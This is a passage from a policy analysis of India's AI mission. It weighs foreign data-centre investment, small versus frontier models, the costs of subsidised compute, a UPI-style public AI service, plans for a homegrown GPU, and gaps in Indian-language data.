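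Indian developers may still have a use for private data centres even though the mission's pool has idle chips. A commercial cloud company has no monthly approval committee and may offer newer chips, so a well-funded start-up could gain a good deal from more capacity nearby. A start-up without money would gain much less, unless competition pushed prices down or the government helped with the bill through vouchers like those the Takshashila Institution proposed.

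The companies' reply is that they bring more than computing:

- **Power:** Google has promised new transmission lines, clean energy and storage in Andhra Pradesh. Transmission is a real weakness in India. Between April and June 2026 the country had to waste 11% of its solar generation because the grid could not carry it, according to Rhodium Group.
- **Skills:** Microsoft aims to train 20 million Indians in AI by 2030 and says it had reached 5.6 million by December 2025. Google's training around Visakhapatnam is far smaller, with places for just over 1,000 local workers and 1,200 students and educators.
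- **Local capacity:** Google says it will favour local suppliers for important infrastructure work. Its undersea cables will also give India an alternative to the existing landing points around Mumbai and Chennai. Vaishnaw expects data centres to create demand for servers and chips made in India.

The power argument is the weakest of these, because data centres also use a lot of electricity. ICICI Securities expects that by 2030 their share of India's electricity consumption will rise from 0.5% to 3% and their water use will more than double. More than half of them are in areas already short of water. When reporters asked about this, Vaishnaw cited one start-up that had cut energy use by 35% and another working on a nuclear generator small enough to fit on a server rack. The first could help, but the second is a long way from supplying a data centre.

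The promise of skills is stronger, although Microsoft could run most of its training without building anything. Rhodium Group warns that states have based their incentives on jobs that data centres cannot deliver. It expects local opposition to grow as long as the computing mainly serves foreign customers.

### Private AI investment in India and the United States

India looks much weaker on another measure, private AI investment. It attracted $1.2 billion in 2024, against $109.1 billion in the US, according to Business Today's *Can India's AI dream survive a 90x funding cap with the US?* (2026). India's figure more than tripled to $4.1 billion in 2025, Basu reports.

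These figures cover a single year and probably count funding for AI companies, not what cloud companies spend on their own data centres. The $70 billion is planned over several years and, if it includes Amazon's full pledge, also covers warehouses and deliveries. Spread evenly over five years, it would be $14 billion a year, more than three times India's private AI investment in 2025. But adding the two together, or using one to dismiss the other, would mix money already invested with money companies have only promised.

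In October, Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) compared larger sums, with the American figure about 50 times the Indian one. The $15 billion is far more than India attracted in 2024 and 2025 combined, so both figures are probably totals over many years.

The funding gap may matter more for access to AI than the number of data centres. Indian start-ups need investors' money to rent computing at commercial prices. Without it, they will still depend on the mission's subsidy, no matter how many data centres foreign companies build.

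## The case for spreading AI use with small models and shared tools

In response to the funding gap, the government argues that India does not need to outspend the United States, because most of the benefit of AI comes from using it. Vaishnaw told a panel at Davos on 20 January that "ROI [return on investment] does not come from creating the largest models" (NDTV, 2026). In an interview published the next day, he predicted that large language models would "become a commodity" and called India the "use case capital of the world" (Business Today, *India to run most AI work on sovereign models within a year*, 2026).

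A better model doesn't help a farmer who can't use it in her own language, or a workshop owner who has never tried one. Private companies have little reason to translate, test and explain AI tools for people who can't pay much, so public money could make a real difference there. It makes less difference in developing the most advanced models, where companies already spend heavily and the results soon become cheap. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, so a government that waits a few months can get much of the benefit without paying for the research.

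India also has plenty of room to catch up in use, since so few of its firms pay for AI.

### What "democratising access" means

Officials call this policy "democratising AI". The Press Information Bureau defines the term as making AI accessible, affordable and usable for a wide range of people. The definition covers computing, data and models as well as finished applications.

The subsidised GPUs are the most developed part, but they mainly help people who build AI tools and only indirectly help those who use them. For users, the main public service so far is Bhashini, the government's translation and speech platform, which supports more than 36 languages. The government also wants to train 10 million people in AI skills, according to Lokmat Times' *India aims to democratise AI through low-cost computing and techno-legal regulation* (2026). One existing course has three 15-hour modules for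 pupils from Class 6 upwards and a 45-hour module for teachers.

The second phase would add secure, tested AI tools for farmers, MSMEs, teachers and health workers, and anyone could use or build on them for free, according to Business Today's *AI Mission 2.0 To Launch ‘AI Like UPI’ Model For Farmers, MSMEs* (2026). That would need a different budget from the first phase's, which set aside far more for computing than for applications.

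### Can small models do 95% of the work?

The policy is affordable only if cheap models are good enough. At Davos, Vaishnaw said that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters could handle nearly 95% of real-world uses.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and they determine how it responds. Models with more parameters can usually store more knowledge and solve harder problems, but they need more memory and computing. At the usual two bytes each, 20 billion parameters fill 40 gigabytes and 50 billion fill 100. Developers can shrink these to about 10 and 25 gigabytes by storing each parameter less precisely, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 56 times the 50 billion at the top of Vaishnaw's range.

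NDTV and Lokmat Times report him as saying that small models could do 95% of the work, while News On AIR's *Future of AI will be shaped by smaller, efficient models* (2026) reports that they already do. The same News On AIR report puts India's 12 planned models at 50 to 120 billion parameters, mostly above the range he had recommended. At the February summit he lowered the share to "more than 90 per cent" and no longer gave a model size.

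Vaishnaw does not appear to have given a source for the 95%. The nearest published figure comes from *Small but Mighty AI* by the investor Tunguz (2024), which put 77% of business use on models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. That figure is now two years old, and more recent data suggests that small models are less dominant. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models. Closed models handled about 70% of that traffic on average, and their makers rarely publish their sizes. Among open models, those under 15 billion parameters were losing share to larger ones. OpenRouter's data excludes models that people run on their own machines, where small ones are most common, so the overall share of small models is probably higher than its traffic suggests.

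Tunguz (2026) calculated that by August 2026, 84% of the text on OpenRouter was going to models that were not state of the art. This supports Vaishnaw's broader point that most users don't need the best model, but it doesn't show that they use small ones, because a cheap, slightly outdated model can still be very large.

#### How small models perform in tests

It is easier to test whether small models *could* do the work. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models small enough to run outside a data centre on about a million standalone questions. About half were real chatbot prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. On the chatbot prompts, a model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as a much larger open model's.

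A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, well inside Vaishnaw's range, succeeded on 69.5% of the questions. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3%. The researchers' headline figure of 88.7% is closer to Vaishnaw's, but it assumes that someone always picks the best of the 20 models for each question, which no real system could do perfectly.

The best single model succeeded on 88.9% of the chatbot prompts but only 64.9% of the main set of reasoning problems. Local models solved under 5% of the hardest reasoning problems, according to the study's results quoted in *Small Is Beautiful* (DSHR's Blog, 2026).

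Small models have improved since then. In *AgentFloor* (2026), a test of 30 tasks that require a model to use software tools, a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5 overall. The Gemma model cost about a fifteenth as much to run on a Mac and a third as much on a rented GPU. But GPT-5 was about nine months old by then, and it still did better on tasks that needed long planning, though neither model was reliable on those.

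The gap was wider in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which covers 729 business tasks. When the models worked through websites, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 68.9% of the tasks, compared with 34.8% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 25.0% for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma. Gemma's score rose to 46.1% when it could type commands directly instead of clicking through pages. Good engineering can therefore make up for part of a model's weakness, which supports spending money on applications.

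Long tasks are hard for small models partly because mistakes add up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never catches its mistakes, will finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time. The largest models have trouble too. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026), leading models often made good progress on 77 long computing tasks without completing them.

The 95% figure looks too high for AI work in general, but it could be about right for short, everyday questions, which are most of what a crop-advice line or a small shop would need AI for. An IT company that wants AI to do a week's programming would need a stronger model.

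The last few per cent may also be worth more than the rest. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, open-weight models handled 29% of the text in June 2026 but accounted for less than 4% of the spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Anthropic's models handled 32% of the text and accounted for 61% of the spending. Higher prices explain some of that difference, but customers who pay them evidently think the harder work is worth the money.

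#### Running them on ordinary processors

Vaishnaw also said that small models can run on widely available CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and that this would make India less dependent on particular foreign suppliers. CPUs can handle light use. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a computer has to read the parameters the model is using from memory. An ordinary desktop reads roughly 100 gigabytes a second, so a compressed 50-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token could produce at most about four tokens a second for one person. That might be enough for a village clinic, but a national service would need GPUs.

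Phones are even more limited. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a compressed 4-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro, where it took 37 seconds per question and got 38% right. Chakravorty reports that India's planned models are meant for small GPU clusters. Using CPUs would not make India self-sufficient either, since most CPUs in its computers are American designs.

### How an "AI like UPI" could work

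UPI, which began in 2016, lets people with accounts at different banks pay each other instantly by phone. A customer links a bank account to an app such as PhonePe or Google Pay, scans a shop's code and enters a PIN. The app sends the request through a central system run by the National Payments Corporation of India, and the customer's bank then transfers the money to the shop's bank. All the apps follow the same rules, so customers can pay shops that use a different app. The apps compete on convenience, and ordinary payments are free for the customer.

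Vaishnaw has given only the outline of an AI version. In one possible version for farmers, the government would test and approve a speech tool, a crop-advice model and a source of market prices that work together in a standard way. A start-up, a state government or a farmers' cooperative could then build an app from them without creating or checking each part. If a better crop model came along, the app could switch to it. This would help small developers most, because they can't afford to do all that work themselves.

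The comparison with UPI is weaker on cost and on mistakes.

#### Who would pay

One more UPI payment takes very little computing, whereas an AI model has to compute each answer. Free payments also cost money to provide. Since abolishing merchants' fees on UPI in 2020, the government has used public money to replace part of the income that banks and payment companies lost.

The cost of short answers looks manageable. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured an 8-billion-parameter model handling 64 questions at once on an Nvidia B200, and their figures work out at about 0.62 seconds of chip time per answer. At the mission's list price of ₹323 an hour, each answer would cost about 6 paise (₹0.06). Answering 100 million questions a day would take about 720 B200s running non-stop and cost about ₹203 crore ($22 million) a year, roughly a tenth of the first phase's average yearly budget.

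But this assumes the chips are always busy. If each chip answered only one question at a time, an answer would take about 25 seconds of chip time and cost ₹2.27, and the yearly bill would be around ₹8,300 crore ($890 million). A real service's bill would fall in between, since people ask more questions during the day than at night. A model in Vaishnaw's range would also cost more. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 used nearly twice as much energy per question as the 8-billion one when each answered one question at a time.

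AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, would cost much more than short answers. The Next Web (2026) reports that companies' AI bills have tripled despite a sharp fall in the price per token, because agents use so many tokens. The government could probably afford to give everyone free short answers, but it would need to limit free use of agents.

Even with the 40% subsidy from the mission's first phase, a start-up that offered the whole ₹203 crore service for free would owe about ₹122 crore, and its losses would grow as more people used its app. Unless the government covered the full cost, developers would have to charge users, sell advertising or find a sponsor such as a state government. Vaishnaw does not appear to have said which he prefers.

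#### Who would answer for mistakes

Banks can check whether the right amount reached the right account in a payment, but bad advice is harder to detect. A farmer who sprays the wrong pesticide may not find out for weeks, and by then it may be impossible to tell whether the advice, the weather or the seed was to blame.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when several organisations supply parts of the same app. The speech tool might transcribe the name of a pest wrongly, the model might then give correct advice for the wrong pest, and the app might leave out a warning. Each supplier could blame another, and all of them could say the government had approved their product. Testing would reduce mistakes, but a model that does well in Hindi may do badly in Santali, and an update can change its answers.

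Vaishnaw does not appear to have explained who would compensate the farmer. The simplest rule would make the organisation that runs the app responsible to its users, and let it recover money from a supplier whose tool was at fault. Small developers might then need insurance or a government guarantee, which would add to the cost of a free service. It would be safer to begin with tools that explain government schemes or translate forms, where people can check the answer, and leave medical and pesticide advice until later.

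### What Bhashini and the farm services have achieved

The government already runs several such services. Bhashini, launched in July 2022, had passed 1.2 million downloads by February 2026 and had more than 450 active customers, presumably organisations using it in their own services. Kisan e-Mitra helps farmers find out about government schemes, and the National Pest Surveillance System uses AI to identify threats to crops.

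The download figure equals less than 0.1% of India's population. It excludes people who use Bhashini through another organisation's website or phone line, so the number of users could be much larger. Even an accurate count of users would not measure how often the translations are right, or how many people got a benefit they would otherwise have missed. The Press Information Bureau says AI is "already making a difference" in several sectors, including farming, but gives no results for harvests, incomes or successful applications.

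This is a serious weakness in the case for diffusion, which depends on use bringing benefits, but it would be fairly cheap to fix. The government could introduce a farm adviser in some randomly chosen districts a season before others, then compare harvests and pesticide spending. Agricultural experts could mark a sample of the answers in each language. If the government is going to pay for many tools in the second phase, it should find out early which ones work.

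### The "application capital" and Nasscom's proposal

The government's aim had not changed by late 2026. On 6 November, a reporter asked Vaishnaw whether a worldwide fall in technology shares was an opportunity for India. He replied that India was still focused on becoming the world's "application capital" for AI, according to Rediff's *India's AI Ambition* (2026). He added that Indian industry was making good progress on models for farming, healthcare and education, but he gave no new budget or target.

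Later that month Nasscom proposed a more detailed plan for its own members. It asked the government to commit in the 2027–28 Budget to an "AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme" for an initial three years, according to Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026). MeitY and the finance ministry would design the scheme with the industry.

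Indian IT companies have traditionally earned much of their money by charging for their employees' time. If AI lets fewer people do the same work, that income could shrink. The scheme would help companies develop AI products to sell by licence, by subscription, or for a fee based on use or results. It would also combine training with supervised work on real projects to help existing staff move into new roles and new recruits gain experience.

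Nasscom wants public money because companies must pay for development and retraining before the new products earn anything, according to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth*. Smaller companies find this hardest because they struggle to hire specialists and can't easily take staff off client work. Nasscom suggested shared technical facilities, expert help and joint projects for them.

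Indian businesses seem to need help adopting AI. Only about a quarter of India's technology services companies had moved AI projects from trials into regular use by June 2026, according to *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026). If technology firms find this difficult, a small textile workshop will probably find it harder.

But Nasscom represents the companies that would receive the money, and the largest of them can afford to retrain their own staff. The case for subsidizing small providers is much stronger, especially those that sell to Indian businesses that don't yet use AI. Much of the industry's work is for clients abroad, so a general subsidy could raise exports while doing little for the farmers, teachers and health workers in Vaishnaw's plan.

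## The case for larger models and more national computing power

India can spread the use of AI only while it has access to good models. Supporters of a more ambitious second phase see a warning in the US directive that cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. They want the government to pay for Indian models that come closer to the most capable models available, and for the computing power to train them.

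### What India risks by relying on foreign models

The brokerage Bernstein made this argument in a report that same month, using the restrictions on Anthropic's models as its example, according to *India Must Build Its Own AI Models to Avoid Foreign Dependence* (2026). The firm called AI "the next fighter jet," according to New India Abroad, and its analysts expect governments to control access to advanced models as they already do with nuclear technology and weapons.

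An Indian company could suffer even if it lost access only to the newest AI models. If it had to build products on older models while competitors elsewhere used the newest ones, good engineers might not make up the difference. This matters a lot for an IT company bidding against American firms, but little for a crop-advice line.

Foreign suppliers can also raise prices or withdraw a model that a business depends on. Viswanathan, a commentator whom NDTV quoted in July 2026, warned that countries that rely entirely on imported AI will keep paying licence fees forever. Bernstein made a similar point in an open letter to the prime minister, reported in Moneylife's *Bernstein Writes Open Letter to PM Modi*. The letter said AI could automate the work of 10 to 15 million people in IT services, outsourcing and multinationals' Indian offices, and that India could become a "permanent consumer" of other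 countries' models. An Indian model would not save those jobs, but more of the income from automating them would stay in India.

A hospital or the army may not want to send sensitive records to a server that a foreign company controls. But a hospital can keep its data in-house by running a foreign open-weight model on its own servers, so India doesn't have to train a model to solve this problem. Training one in India would mainly let the government know what went into it, which matters most in defence.

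The argument that training large models builds skills is harder to answer. A company that releases an open-weight model gives away the finished parameters, but usually not the training data or the lessons from failed experiments. Those lessons are valuable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven the recent growth in what models can do more than extra computing has. Engineers learn much of what they know about this by running large training jobs themselves, and India has few places where they can. If it had more, some engineers would take their skills abroad, but others would start companies or teach.

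### Who wants a larger programme

*Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reports that computing providers and start-ups working on advanced technology asked the government in September 2025 to double the mission's budget. The money would subsidise more GPUs and bring in more companies to build large and small models. One person close to the discussions said the government was willing to double the budget "in blocks", but a senior official said that MeitY had received no such proposal and was not considering one.

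Outlook Business' *How India’s ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer* presented the increase as the government's own plan, although a source told reporters that officials had not decided the amount or the timing. The computing providers had a commercial interest in the increase because they would sell the extra GPU-hours.

The same ₹20,000 crore figure appeared a year later in the proposed National Frontier AI and Compute Fund, which does not yet seem to have approval. It is unclear whether the fund grew out of the 2025 request. Not all of its supporters want frontier models. Jagran reports that K.B.S. Sidhu's proposals for Punjab are mostly about using AI, although he also thinks Mohali's IT cluster could support data centres and wants the state to plan land and power for them now.

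The largest estimate of what India needs comes from the mission's chief executive, who expects the next phase of AI research to require more than 100,000 GPUs, over two and a half times the current pool. He put the cost of 1,000 GPUs at ₹500 crore to ₹800 crore, so buying 100,000 would cost ₹50,000 crore to ₹80,000 crore ($5.4 billion to $8.6 billion).

Renting the GPUs would spread the cost over time. At the average lowest bid of ₹115 an hour, 100,000 GPUs running non-stop would cost about ₹10,070 crore a year. With the usual 40% subsidy, the government would pay about ₹4,030 crore a year, so a ₹20,000 crore fund would last about five years. If the government paid the whole bill, as it does for the foundation-model teams, the fund would last about two years. These estimates assume a large rise in demand, but officials say users aren't taking up the GPUs already on offer.

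The finance minister appeared to have different priorities in her February 2026 Budget speech. All 11 mentions of AI were about using it in areas such as farming, education and governance, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

### How long a frontier training run would take

Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). The total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

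An Nvidia H100 spends part of its time waiting for data and for other chips, so this calculation assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum at 16-bit precision. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds, or about 69.4 million GPU-hours.

| H100s working as one machine | What the number represents | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | A large cluster for one start-up | 706 |
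| 12,896 | All the H100s in the mission's first round of bids | 224 |
| 38,000 | The whole pool, if every chip were an H100 | 76 |
| 100,000 | The chief executive's estimate of future need | 29 |

A start-up with 4,096 chips would need almost two years, by which time its methods would be out of date. It would need about 32,000 H100s to finish in three months.

The cost is less daunting. At the mission's on-demand price of ₹153 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about ₹1,062 crore ($114 million). That is just over 5% of the proposed fund and less than a quarter of the first phase's computing budget. However, the run would use more than seven times as many GPU-hours as the mission had granted to its 237 projects combined by July 2026. This estimate also excludes staff, data, failed runs and the many smaller experiments that come before a large run.

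A model of the size India has already planned needs far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers estimate training operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. A model that uses all of its 120 billion parameters for every token, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which the 4,096-chip cluster could do in 51 days. The second phase would need about 14 times as much computing per model to reach 10²⁶.

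Even that might not match the largest models. Kaplan's statement covers "most" of Anthropic's 2026 releases, and the biggest may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in its first stage of training. If so, 38,000 H100s would need more than three years to complete that stage.

### Why the pool can't work as one machine

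The GPUs in India's common compute pool belong to many companies and sit in different data centres, but the government has sometimes treated them as a single computer. In March 2025 the Press Information Bureau called the pool a "common computing facility" of 18,693 GPUs, with nearly nine times the capacity of the Chinese model DeepSeek and about two-thirds of what ChatGPT runs on. DeepSeek's developers, however, could use their chips together.

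Business Standard counted 14 successful bidders in October 2026, with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. In August, the government had put the number of providers at 15, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. H100s made up 12,896 of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round, but ten companies shared that round.

The distance between chips matters because they have to keep exchanging results during training. In the usual method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. The groups then combine their corrections to the parameters, and none can start the next step until the corrections have been combined.

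Each set of corrections to the 120-billion-parameter model would take up 240 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A cluster of 4,096 H100s would process a batch of 16 million tokens in about seven seconds. Sending the corrections to another city over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would then take 19 seconds, so the chips would sit idle most of the time. Inside a data centre built for training, thousands of faster links share this traffic.

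Mixing chips causes more delays. An Nvidia L4 is about an eighth as fast as an H100 and has less than a third of the memory, so the H100 would often have to wait for the L4. Engineers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it could run well on Google's or Amazon's.

Researchers have developed training methods that let sites exchange model updates less often. Large technology companies have trained models across several of their own sites, using matching chips and fast connections between the sites. IndiaAI, by contrast, combines offers from separate providers and sets prices chip by chip, which is a sensible way to serve hundreds of small projects. A frontier programme would need a different tender, for tens of thousands of identical chips from a single provider in one place.

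### Is the programme too small to compete?

Microsoft plans about $170 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The proposed ₹20,000 crore fund would cover less than five days of that spending.

Bernstein made this objection in 2025, warning that the mission, "spread thinly across a handful of startups", "barely registers globally" (Aryan, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission runs into challenges*). Its analysts expected American companies to dominate AI as they had dominated earlier technologies. The number of teams has since grown. If the government divided the Innovation Centre's ₹1,971 crore equally among the 20 model proposals it had chosen by July 2026, each would get about ₹99 crore ($10.6 million). That is less than a tenth of the computing cost of one run of 10²⁶ operations, although the teams can also draw on the compute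 pillar.

Bernstein's later call for Indian models is consistent with this, because a government can need its own models and still spend too little on each. The brokerage suggested specialised models for areas such as healthcare and defence, where India would not have to beat American companies at everything.

Supporters of larger models can also reply that Microsoft's spending is the wrong comparison. Much of it pays for data centres that serve customers around the world, and India could train a model without data centres on that scale. Training a model to a given standard also needs less computing as methods improve, and Nesov estimates that methods new in 2026 cut the amount by about two-thirds. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their best methods, so an Indian team that spent 10²⁶ operations would probably get a weaker model than Anthropic would with the same amount.

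Open-weight models are a more serious problem for this case. The best of them are only about four months behind the best closed models, and an Indian team could spend ₹1,000 crore on a model that ends up further behind. A foreign government can't easily take back a model that Indian engineers have downloaded, so India can protect itself against another cut-off by keeping copies of good open-weight models and enough chips to run them.

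That protection would weaken if companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, or if the government decided not to trust Chinese models for sensitive work. An Indian model would be insurance against either. This is a reasonable case for funding one or two strong teams, but a poor one for sharing the money among 20.

### Competing with discounted foreign models

Indian developers would still have to find customers. Bernstein warned in 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity could undercut Indian start-ups by offering discounted versions of their products. A training subsidy doesn't solve this, because a start-up also has to pay for computing each time someone uses its model.

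The brokerage's remedies include rules to keep data in India, "sovereign procurement" and ownership requirements, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Google & Perplexity’s Entry Puts India’s Tech Sovereignty at Risk*. The brokerage has also suggested that India "restrict or pace access to global AI models" while local ones develop, according to a summary from Jindal Global University.

Restricting foreign models would do most Indians more harm than good. It would raise costs for the small firms that the government wants to start using AI, and it would cause them the same loss of access that makes dependence on foreign models dangerous. A better option is government purchasing, in which ministries could promise to buy from an Indian developer whose model passed open tests. This would give the developer a steady income without limiting anyone else's choice.

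### Imported chips and partial independence

India would still depend on foreign hardware. It currently imports all its GPUs, according to Rediff's *IIT Delhi Breakthrough* (2026), and the US could restrict chip sales as it restricted Fable 5. According to the Jindal summary, Bernstein criticizes the mission for spending less than 20% of its budget on building foundation models and much more on imported hardware. Bernstein overstates the contrast, since the teams building models also use the hardware, but is right that buying more chips deepens this dependence.

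Dependence on foreign models, however, carries a more immediate risk than dependence on foreign chips. A company can cut off access to a model overnight, whereas chips already in Indian data centres would keep working for years. An export ban would stop India from expanding and make repairs harder, but it would leave time to find other suppliers. Control over models and data is therefore useful even without control over chips. ISAS (2026), a research institute at the National University of Singapore, similarly argues that India can reduce its dependence step by step through open-source work and partnerships with companies, without matching US and Chinese spending.

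### The plan for an Indian-designed GPU

The government also wants India to have its own GPU. In an interview on 4 November 2026, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the project would take about 24 months under the Semicon 2.0 chip programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. That puts the target in late 2028. Two days after the interview, Vaishnaw said officials were still finalising the roadmap, Open Magazine reported. At that point the project had a possible source of money but no published specification or named designer.

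In a July interview reported in The Pioneer's *Semicon 2.0 equity incentives to boost AI chip investment* (2026), Krishnan explained how the funding for advanced chips would work. He said designing a high-end chip costs ₹1,000 crore ($108 million) or more, while the existing incentive scheme gives a company only about ₹15 crore. Under the new programme, the government would invest alongside approved venture capital funds. Krishnan said this would bring in more money and let investors choose the companies, because the government lacks the capacity to pick them. The drawback is that a designer must first persuade an investor that it can sell chips in competition with Nvidia.

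The plan covers chip design, and Krishnan did not expect India to make advanced chips yet. The industry generally counts chips made at 7 nanometres or below as advanced, and a smaller number means a newer, denser manufacturing process. India's first chip factory will start at 28 nanometres, while Nvidia's H100 uses a 4-nanometre process. An Indian GPU for training large models would therefore have to come from a foreign factory, probably in Taiwan. The US government could still interfere, as it did in 2020 when its export rules stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for China's Huawei.

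India has some related experience. In September 2026, researchers at IIT Delhi demonstrated what officials called the first working Indian-designed "micro-GPU", according to Rediff. They ran it on a reprogrammable chip, which engineers use to test a design before paying a factory to make it. The micro-GPU draws graphics for products such as industrial control screens. The team next plans a version with 8 to 16 cores on a 65-nanometre process, which is far too old to make chips for training large models. Several Indian companies also make servers, and the state-run Centre for Development of Advanced Computing has developed its own AI server platform, Rudra, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026).

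India will need software as well as hardware, because developers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips. Even if an Indian GPU arrived on time in 2028 and matched the H100, it would be about six years behind Nvidia. It could still be useful for running the small models that Vaishnaw favours, where a low price matters more than top speed.

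## The case for putting data, skills and safety first

Other critics accept the mission's size but think the first phase paid for the wrong things. Datasets, skills and safety together get about a quarter as much as computing. These critics want the second phase to pay for things that companies have little reason to provide, such as recordings of small languages, research training and independent tests of AI systems.

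### Sahdev's argument

Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, made the case for data in a newspaper column in August 2026. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, compares computing to a stove and data to the ingredients, and complains that India has mostly bought stoves. His argument has five steps:

1. Before subsidising anything, a government should ask whether it would happen without public money.
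2. Computing would. Chips and software improve, large companies compete, and the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls every year. A subsidy mostly buys "a few years of speed".
3. GPUs also lose value. Sahdev expects a chip bought in 2026 to be scrap by the middle of the next decade.
4. Indian-language data is getting scarcer. Machine-written text is filling the web, and models that learn from it lose rare words and regional usage. Much local knowledge exists only in the speech of old people, and tighter privacy laws make large collections more expensive to assemble.
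5. The next rupee should therefore go to data, because India can buy computing later but can't record a language after its last speakers have died.

Sahdev wants to keep the computing subsidy, because a start-up that can't afford a GPU can't begin. He wants extra money to pay people to record languages that have no written collections, and to digitize court records, farm advice notes and All India Radio's tapes. He also wants the government to settle who owns the data that public platforms such as Bhashini generate.

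Sahdev takes his budget figures from the Takshashila Institution, which observed that the pillars other than computing did not seem to be getting much funding. It also found that over 85% of the computing subsidy paid out by early 2026 had gone to Indian generative AI models. The teams building those models need Indian-language data as well as chips, so a shortage of data would reduce the value of the computing they receive. But Takshashila suggests that one purpose of the subsidy is to create demand for Indian data centres, which Sahdev doesn't discuss.

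### Will computing get cheaper anyway?

The point about ageing chips is weaker than it looks, because private providers own the GPUs in the pool and bear the loss as the chips age. The October 2026 round could shift some of that loss to the government, which plans to guarantee usage in phases for up to five years, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). If the guarantee fixed the price of an H100 at ₹140 an hour for all five years and market prices fell by 30% a year, the government could be paying ₹140 in the fifth year for time worth about ₹34.

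Prices may not fall that fast. The cost of reaching a given level of capability drops sharply, but customers expect more each year, and developers have responded by using more computing. Memory chips, which GPUs need in large amounts, were also scarce in 2026. Sahdev quotes the mission's subsidised rate of about ₹65 an hour but gives no market prices to show whether rents were rising or falling.

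The mission's price for an on-demand H100 SXM has not changed since May 2025, but the cap on new bids makes it a poor indicator of rents in the wider market. If market rents rose, the listed price would stay the same and providers would offer fewer chips.

The list gives a rough idea of how long a start-up would have to wait for market prices to match the mission's 40% subsidy. If prices fell 30% a year, the wait would be about 17 months. If they fell at the pace of the mission's H100 price, which dropped 10% between January 2025 and March 2026, it would be more than five years. A company that can't pay for computing in 2026 may close before prices fall that far.

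Sahdev's price argument is therefore stronger against guaranteeing years of computing at a fixed price than against helping a team that is ready to use computing now.

### What AIKosh holds

AIKosh, the mission's data platform, opened on 6 March 2025 with just over 300 datasets and 80 models. By December it had 5,722 datasets from 54 contributors, according to the Press Information Bureau. *Accessing AI Data*, an article by Sachdeva, a research intern at the Indian think tank IMPRI, lists 13,970 datasets and 329 models as of 2 August 2026.

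Anyone can download the open datasets. Users can see the entries for restricted datasets but need the contributor's approval to download them. Private datasets are available only to people the contributor chooses. Only institutions can add data, which excludes independent researchers and most of the people who might record a small language in their own village.

Use has grown more slowly than the collection. AIKosh had 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads in August, or about two downloads per user and four per dataset or model. A few popular items probably account for many of the downloads, so most of the collection may have had very little use.

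Sachdeva reports that two of the government's chosen model-builders, Sarvam AI and BharatGen, have trained models on data from AIKosh. But she notes that MeitY set no target for the platform and that there are no figures on whether its contents helped anyone build anything. She recommends a team to check the data's quality and a public list of the projects that use each dataset. Both would cost little, and the government could use the list to decide which kinds of data to pay for next.

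The mission held a workshop on AIKosh on 20 August with officials, companies and researchers, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India’s AI-ready data ecosystem* (2026). The statistics ministry's most senior official opened the workshop. His ministry could be a useful partner, but its surveys would do little to improve speech recognition.

### Which languages still lack data

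The total number of datasets is a poor measure of language coverage, because one entry might be a table of rainfall and another a thousand hours of speech. Counting the languages covered gives a rough measure of the gap. India's 2011 census listed 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers. Bhashini, the government's main language service, supports a little over 36 languages, which leaves about 85 uncovered.

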